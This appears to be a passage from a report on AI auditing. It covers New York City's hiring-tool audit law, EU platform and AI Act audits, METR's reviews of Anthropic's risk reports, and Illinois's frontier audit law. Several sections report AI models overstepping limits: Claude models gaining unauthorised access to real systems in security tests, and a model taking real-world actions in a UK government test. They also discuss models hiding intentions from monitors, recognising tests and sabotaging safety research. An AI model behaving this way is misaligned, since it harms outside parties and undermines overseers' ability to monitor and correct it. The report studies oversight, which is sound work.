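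An employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it secret. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives lawyers evidence for a discrimination case that could cost much more.

The published results look suspiciously good. Wright and colleagues collected 386 ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, although another figure in their study implies about 15. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

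The law relies mainly on job seekers avoiding employers with biased tools, so these gaps undermine it. Even when an employer had published an audit, students often struggled to find it, and none of the reports had enough information to help someone decide whether to apply.

### What auditors told researchers

For that companion study, *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Most liked the law's aims but didn't think it worked well. One compared the law to the first pancake in the pan, which is always bad but makes the later ones better.

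The auditors' biggest practical problem was getting data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor often holds the records and may refuse to share them, sometimes citing a confidentiality agreement. One auditor said they had to be aggressive with a vendor to get enough data for a proper audit.

The rules give little guidance on which records to use. The same auditor said that a dishonest firm could easily pick rows of data that gave "stellar results". The city forbids auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said that some still guessed from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because about half of Americans are.

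Auditors also disagreed about their role. Some only calculated the ratios, while others helped clients prepare for the audit or fix problems it found. In some early cases, another department of the employer did the audit, which the city's guide doesn't allow.

In the interviews, auditors also described some benefits that do not depend on the impact ratios. One said that clients ended up with a single document describing their AI system, and another said that employees had begun to feel entitled to a say in how their company used AI.

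### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe 44 reports they had found by early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, wrote more than half of the reports.

At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is consistent with the low share of such ratios that Wright and colleagues found, because one audit can contain many ratios. If each audit had 23 ratios, and each ratio independently had a 3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of the audits would have at least one. Every low ratio involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

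Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used *test data*. The law allows this when there are too few real records, but the city sets no standards for it. In some cases, auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit will almost always give ratios near 1 if it includes enough people, but the result is worthless because the tool never scored anyone.

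Audits based on real records have problems too, because the law lets employers pool data from different companies that use the same tool. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and these audits seem to share some results. A reader often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit, which matters because each employer may set a different cut-off score.

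Missing data is more serious still. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could matter, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.8. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the rate would be 90 ÷ 150, or 60%, and women would be ahead. In general,

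*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

where the tool selected *s* of the *n* people known to belong to a group, and *x* people are unknown.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits wherever an audit gave the number of unknown applicants. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, which is an extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. The second assumption is more realistic, but it still leaves a lot of doubt about ratios that look acceptable.

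Some companies drew confident conclusions anyway. One auditor gave "pass" marks in audits where most applicants' details were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had given a failing mark.

They also found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using their tools and so needed no new audit, or they may have broken the law. Some employers had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. The researchers recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency for a permanent public archive. That would make published audits easier to find, but it would show which audits were missing only if employers also had to declare the tools they consider exempt.

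### How the city enforces the law

In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Their firm, DCI, is one of the three main auditors under the law, so it could gain business from stricter enforcement.

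The department reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers published the results. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so the department checked only employers that had at least tried to comply.

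The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources led it to rely mainly on complaints. But null compliance would produce that lack of evidence whether or not violations were common. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly and consult the city's technology experts. It refused to study why it gets so few complaints, set up a way to find violations nobody has complained about, or investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Those refusals may matter more than the promises, since an applicant who doesn't know a tool rejected her can't complain about it.

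Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but it doesn't change what employers must audit.

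### The yearly audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether the company meets its duties under the act, including those on removing content, on the *recommender systems* that choose what people see, and on assessing risks such as the spread of illegal material. Unlike auditors in New York, they have a legal right to see the company's data, enter its premises and get answers from its staff.

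According to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a deadline. The company then has a month to say what it will do, and must justify rejecting any recommendation.

The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails one duty out of a hundred therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that fails them all. To compare two platforms, a reader has to look at the conclusions on individual duties.

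The auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", in the phrase that *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) quotes. In accounting, this means a high level of confidence but not certainty. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), the EU's draft rules told auditors to consider three risks that accountants also use. *Inherent risk* is the chance of a violation if the company took no precautions, *control risk* is the chance that the company's own checks would miss it, and *detection risk* is the chance that the auditor would miss it too. Accountants often multiply them:

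chance of an undetected violation = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

An auditor who overestimates a platform's own controls will test its algorithm too little. Suppose the auditor puts the inherent risk that the platform shows children targeted advertising at 50%, and the control risk, the chance that the platform's own checks miss such a violation, at 40%. To keep the chance of an undetected violation at 5%, the auditor needs tests that would miss at most 25% of the violations those checks miss. But if the platform's checks actually miss 80%, the same tests leave a 10% chance.

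Accounting firms did many of the first audits, which the audited companies published in late 2024. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and Google Search, and KPMG audited TikTok.

Researchers want auditors to test more of what the platforms do. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined first-round reports on social media, including how they handled the platforms' duty to offer recommendations that aren't based on profiling. It favours testing the algorithms directly. An auditor could confirm that the platform has a switch to turn off profiling and read the engineers' description of it. A stronger test would be to create some accounts that watch only football and others that watch only cookery, turn profiling off on all of them, and see whether the football accounts still get more football than the cookery accounts.

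*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) looks at how auditors could sample a platform's content and have it legally analysed. The sample has to be large, because if one post in 1,000 is illegal, a random sample of 1,000 posts has a 37% chance of containing no illegal posts.

One audit covers a long list of duties, and auditors who give reasonable assurance never promised to study every algorithm in depth. That is a good reason not to expect too much of a positive opinion, but it does less to justify relying on documents where a simple experiment would settle the matter.

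The European Commission can also fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover without waiting for an audit. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from its own investigation.

### Who will check high-risk systems under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is intended for use in certain areas, such as employment, education or border control, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. The developer must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have their own code of practice.

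For most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, the developer does the assessment itself. It checks its quality procedures, compares its technical documents with the act's requirements, and confirms that it built the system as the documents describe. Then it signs a declaration that the system complies. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) calls such duties "predominantly self-regulatory". This process is an evaluation rather than an audit because no independent assessor takes part.

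Some AI systems need an outside check. Unless the developer of a face-recognition system has fully applied the EU's official standards, it must use a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. If AI is part of a product that already needs a notified body's approval, that body assesses the AI too.

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, but the act's assessments of high-risk systems are not compulsory yet, so there are no results from compulsory assessments to judge. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone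 systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies the standards and guidelines they need before the requirements begin.

The amendments may also help with the missing demographic data that has spoiled many of New York's audits. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. If a developer can lawfully record applicants' ethnicity for this purpose, and applicants are willing to state it, its calculations would include fewer people whose ethnicity is unknown.

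### How the three laws compare

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | AI Act, most stand-alone high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | No required result | The platform's duties under the act | Requirements on data, accuracy, documents and human oversight |
| Who checks | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | The developer |
| Access | Whatever the employer and vendor provide | Legal right to data, premises and answers | Full, because the developer checks its own system |
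| Publication | Rates and impact ratios | Report without its confidential parts | Usually a register entry, without test results |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company |

Outsiders can check the numbers in New York's audits because employers had to publish the counts behind the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues used those counts to recalculate ratios and spot implausible ones. A low ratio is still only a reason to investigate, and the law doesn't produce a reliable estimate of how many biased tools employers use.

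A negative opinion under the Digital Services Act means that an auditor with access to internal information found at least one breach. A positive opinion is more useful than the impact ratios an employer posts on its website, because the auditor had to judge the company against legal duties. But outsiders can't repeat most of the audit without the confidential evidence, so they have to trust the auditor's methods.

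Compared with either kind of audit, a developer's declaration under the AI Act will be weaker evidence that the system works as it should. Its main value will be legal, because the developer takes responsibility for the claim and has to keep documents that a regulator can demand. If a hiring tool rejects qualified women, the regulator can compare those documents with the tool's behaviour and order the developer to fix the tool or withdraw it from sale.

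## How are the leading AI developers audited today?

Outsiders examine the leading AI developers more closely than they did a year ago, but mostly by invitation and on terms the companies have agreed to. Much of the deepest work comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models. Many of its published reviews concern Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### What has changed since December 2025

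Brundage and colleagues described outside assessments of the leading AI developers as they stood in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same black-box access as any customer. They tested a model once, and companies often updated it afterwards without letting the evaluators test it again. Confidential contracts set the terms of the assessments. Participation was voluntary, and a few developers accounted for most of it. Evaluators concentrated on what models could do and paid little attention to how the companies were run.

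Auditors' access has changed the most. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, the models' unedited reasoning and other non-public information. METR was assessing the risk of *misalignment*, where a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, in AI agents working inside the companies. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting employee-like access. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the team's six members get company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Most other outside testers probably still see little more than a customer does.

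There has been less progress in moving from one-off tests to ongoing auditing. METR's pilot with four companies covered a single month, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come out weeks or months after the reports do. Embedded staff could follow changes as they happen, but that arrangement is too new to judge.

The contracts are now less secret. METR begins its reports by stating whether the company had the right to remove anything, whether it did, and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material.

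Participation in audits is still mostly voluntary, though new American laws are starting to change that. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have piloted risk assessments with it.

Evaluators have also begun to look at how companies work. METR has studied how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic and investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

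### The four AI Assurance Levels

Because outside reviews differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs). A level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is. An audit at a high AAL could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| | AAL-1, limited | AAL-2, moderate | AAL-3, high | AAL-4, very high |
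|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Access | Queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Grey-box access; safety documents, incident records, samples of training logs; staff from several departments | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision | The same, plus computing hardware and physical sites |
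| Methods | Private tests, brief red-teaming, reading documents, some interviews | Repeating some of the company's own tests, longer red-teaming, comparing policy with practice | Constant monitoring of models and computing power; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records, rewards for whistleblowers |
| Can detect | Obvious dangerous abilities, basic failures of safeguards | Negligence, cherry-picked results, rules that staff ignore | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
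| Can miss | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Undisclosed systems, sophisticated fraud | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Entirely new ways to evade inspection |
| Feasible (January 2026 estimate) | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a developer says that its best model can't write working malware and that a safety committee approves every release. AAL-1 auditors would spend a few weeks trying to get the model to write malware, and would read the committee's rules. AAL-2 auditors would also compare the committee's minutes with the release dates, and might find a release the committee never discussed. But they could easily miss a second, stronger model that nobody had mentioned. AAL-3 auditors would look for that model in the records of computer use, because training it would have occupied thousands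 of processors. Because the company might have forged those records, AAL-4 auditors would inspect the processors.

Audits at the two lower levels can therefore catch mistakes, but they rely on the company not to lie. AAL-1 auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries wouldn't call such a review an audit. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They think AAL-4 may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

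In giving dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues assumed that large investments would begin soon, and even then they called the dates uncertain. At the time, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

### Should auditors examine the whole company?

The higher levels require auditors to look beyond any single model. Brundage and colleagues want them to study a company's models, systems, computing hardware and governance together, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest.

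Hardware records can reveal training runs that the company didn't mention, or show that it has lost track of its own activities. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and under what pressure, also helps an auditor decide how much to trust it.

A recent case shows why records matter in an audit. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found no others as serious. METR didn't discover the fourth incident,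 but having to hand over the records made Anthropic look again. Testing the current model would not have revealed the incident, which involved an early version in January.

There are three main objections to auditing whole companies. The first is cost, though a company that spends billions of dollars on AI can afford $1 million for an AAL-2 audit. The second is that few people are qualified to do one, and their time is harder to find than the money. Brundage and colleagues also worry that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones will bear costs that their competitors avoid.

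Companies also object that auditors could leak their secrets. Other industries manage this risk with monitored laptops, work on the company's premises, and "clean teams" whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. An audit can also be divided so that no one auditor sees everything. These measures protect secrets during the audit, but do not settle how much of the evidence the public may see afterwards.

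The lack of standards is the hardest problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) of METR worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge the investigators too.

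Cotra's objection is right about misalignment but weaker for other subjects. An auditor can already check whether a company followed its own release procedure, or whether a contractor could copy a model's weights. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards to audit against.

### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* about twice a year. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and raises the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

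The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument for "low" as numbered claims. The report claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that their known misalignment should do little harm. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere without anyone noticing is very unlikely. If a model did attempt something catastrophic, safeguards such as monitoring would probably stop it, although Anthropic is less sure of this if the misalignment is unnoticed and pervasive. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so not an independent reviewer.

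METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They didn't have employee-like access because Anthropic had engaged them before announcing it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

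METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But its main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

A hypothetical calculation shows why the reason matters. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a model is able to cause one, tries to, and gets past the safeguards. If the chances are 2%, 10% and 20%, the overall risk is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.04%. A reviewer who isn't convinced by the evidence for the last two figures can say only that the risk is at most 2%, which may still count as low. Now suppose the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough. The risk is 1% if the other two figures are sound, but without them the reviewer can say only that it is at most 50%.

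In METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the rating but judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there was one.

The public also saw less than METR did, because Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could warn readers of this but couldn't show them the examples.

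The review counts as an audit under Birhane and colleagues' broad definition. METR is independent of the team that built the models, it assessed a named company's claim, and it published the result so that others could hold the company accountable. But "low risk" is a loose criterion, and nothing obliged Anthropic to act on the criticism. METR also ran no tests of its own for the review, so its access and methods fell short of what the table lists for AAL-1.

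### The 2025 review of the sabotage report

METR had done a more thorough review a year earlier. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) argued that the risk of Claude models causing a catastrophe through sabotage, such as spoiling safety research or planting flaws in code, was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) checked that argument as it applied to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

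Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft on August 20, followed by sample data from earlier tests and an internal team's critique of the draft. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, which led to its most useful discovery.

Anthropic's case depended partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to hide them instead of dropping them. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report as a result.

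METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's replies, to check whether their answers matched the company's. It managed to interview only one, and found no substantial inconsistencies. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models, adjusted for better training methods.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists 3 and 9. One of the remaining significant issues was that a model might learn to hide its goals without putting them into words. Another was that it might behave well because it recognised a test. Anthropic had also not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. It judged the redactions reasonable, since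 they covered matters such as how Anthropic filters its training data.

Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of them work at METR, so their judgement isn't wholly independent. The label fits the review's use of documents and an interview and its reliance on the company's word, but METR had also measured the models' abilities itself earlier, for other purposes.

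METR agreed with Anthropic in both reviews, but its 2025 endorsement was stronger. That year, METR spent two months questioning the evidence and found it rigorous enough overall to support the conclusion. A year later, METR had only one document to review, and it found the case inadequate for much more capable models.

METR had also criticised Anthropic's reasoning in between. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and said the model might have recognised some of the tests. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI automating AI research. Both times, Anthropic drafted changes to its report, and METR updated its review to cover them.

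### What deeper access has produced so far

On November 5, 2026, METR published two reports from a much deeper look at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that much of what it had to leave out could be interpreted in several ways.

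The drawback of deep access is that the better-informed review rests largely on evidence readers can't see, while the lightweight October review had no redactions. Cotra's test for a good investigation is whether outsiders can read the evidence and form their own view, and here they mostly can't. The public has to trust METR's judgement, so METR's independence matters more.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take back whatever authority it has given METR.

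METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times in the past year, which suggests that friendship hasn't silenced it. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Unlike a bank examiner, METR has no legal powers. It can publish criticism but can't make Anthropic change anything, and it needs Anthropic's permission to keep working inside the company.

### Government testers

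The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that these tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed. The institutes are independent of the developers and test named models. But the tests are voluntary, and there is usually no published standard for how bad a result must be to delay a release. The tests are best described as third-party evaluations. They would be audits if the developer and the institute agreed on such a standard in advance.

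The British institute's 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 shows the difference. To measure the model's hacking ability, the institute asked it to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, with its usual safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The test was designed to measure skill, but it also revealed something important about the model's behaviour. The institute no longer turns on internet access as standard in such tests.

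### Testers named in system cards

A developer describes a new model's abilities and risks in a *system card*. Many cards mention outside testers, but Brundage and colleagues found that some don't name them and many leave out the testers' methods. A reader can't tell whether an unnamed tester was independent, so mentioning one isn't evidence of an audit.

Some testers publish their own accounts, which are more useful. METR (2026) describes its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a progress report. For the earlier GPT-5, METR had asked OpenAI to complete a checklist like the one it later sent to Anthropic. Most such work is still evaluation rather than auditing, because the developer alone decides what to do about the result. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. Each knows what to look for, but they are competitors, and neither had to meet a standard set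 by the other.

### Industry guidance and the EU code

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has published initial best practices for outside assessments. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, works on standards for how evaluators conduct them. This work could supply rules for audits, but it is not itself auditing because it doesn't examine a particular company or model. Developers also have an interest in keeping the Frontier Model Forum's guidance easy to follow.

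The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer. Companies that sign it commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the models that pose the most serious risks, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. Brundage and colleagues find that the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

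An evaluation under the code has a named target and an independent evaluator, and the code contains commitments that a company can break. But the evaluator supplies only part of the evidence for a report that the company writes and sends to the European AI Office, which supervises these models. The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can challenge that decision. The AI Office could therefore use the outside evaluation as evidence in an audit, but the evaluation is not itself an audit.

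## What do the new American laws on auditing frontier developers require?

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. From 2028, each of these companies must hire an auditor every year to check whether the company obeyed the state's rules and followed its own published safety plan. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the company's models are safe. California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. Members of Congress have proposed national audits, which could replace the Illinois audits before those begin.

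### Who needs an audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. The state's House had passed it by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The audit requirement applies to *large frontier developers*, which are companies that meet two conditions. The company must have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand processors that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take almost four months to do that many. The company and its affiliates must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with such a model but less revenue needs no audit, however much it has raised from investors, but it must still publish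 basic facts about its models and report serious incidents.

The act addresses *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control. The act does not cover biased answers or bad medical advice.

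### What the auditor has to check

From January 1, 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards the company will then apply, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its models inside the company. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model.

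The yearly audits begin on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, if that is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary for clients of the law firm Skadden, describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the act. But the act requires an audit only of compliance with Section 10, which contains the duties just described. The duty to report a serious incident to the state within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are outside Section 10, so an auditor could leave both out.

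The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. It must describe and explain any material deviation, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the information the auditor saw, and name everyone who worked on the audit. The lead auditor must sign the report.

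The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. Auditors must have shown that they are competent, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could qualify by hiring such people. The rule on financial interests doesn't cover friendships or past jobs, but the audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit.

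Auditors have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require auditors to read these materials on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes.

The act doesn't set a minimum length for the audit or require the auditor to test a model. An audit that assessed internal controls in detail would fit the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels, at which auditors compare a company's policies with what its staff do. But an auditor who read documents for a few weeks and interviewed some managers might also satisfy the act. Readers would have to study the audit report's methods section to tell which kind of audit was done.

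### Who sees the report, and what happens if there isn't one

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The developer redacts the report itself. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain in general terms what it removed and why. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The act does exempt unredacted reports held by state officials from public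 records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some, but they didn't explain how.

This is a serious weakness. Suppose an auditor finds that contractors could copy a model's weights, and the developer redacts the whole finding on cybersecurity grounds. It is sensible to hide the details from the public, because a thief could use them, but the attorney general gets the same redacted version and needs to know whether the problem was a minor lapse or a breach of the framework.

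A developer that skips the audit, doesn't publish the report or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at their second level costs $1 million or more, so the penalty for a first violation could be no more than the price of the audit. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Most developers will probably care more about the embarrassment of having no audit to publish than about the penalty.

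### Why a clean report doesn't mean a safe model

The auditor judges the developer largely by a framework that the developer wrote. For example, a framework might require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 70% on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. If a new model scores 65% and the developer releases it without those safeguards, the auditor would confirm the score and report that the developer complied. The act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether a model that scores 65% is safe to release.

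The company can also change the threshold. If the next model scores 75%, the company could raise the threshold to 80%, release the model, and publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days of the change. An auditor could confirm that the company had followed every step.

Illinois requires companies to describe in their frameworks how they set their thresholds, but it doesn't specify how strict those thresholds should be. By contrast, the hospital's contract in the sepsis example required the model to catch at least 75% of cases, and the developer couldn't change that figure alone.

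The penalties may encourage developers to make vague promises. A developer that promises "four weeks of testing by outside experts" can be fined if the testing lasts only three, but it would be almost impossible to prove that it had broken a promise of "appropriate testing".

A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. Frameworks are public, so journalists, customers and rival companies can compare them and ask why one threshold is so much higher than another. An audit makes this comparison more useful because it is evidence that a company does what its framework describes. That evidence is valuable, but it would be wrong to report that a model "passed its safety audit".

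### California's rules for auditors

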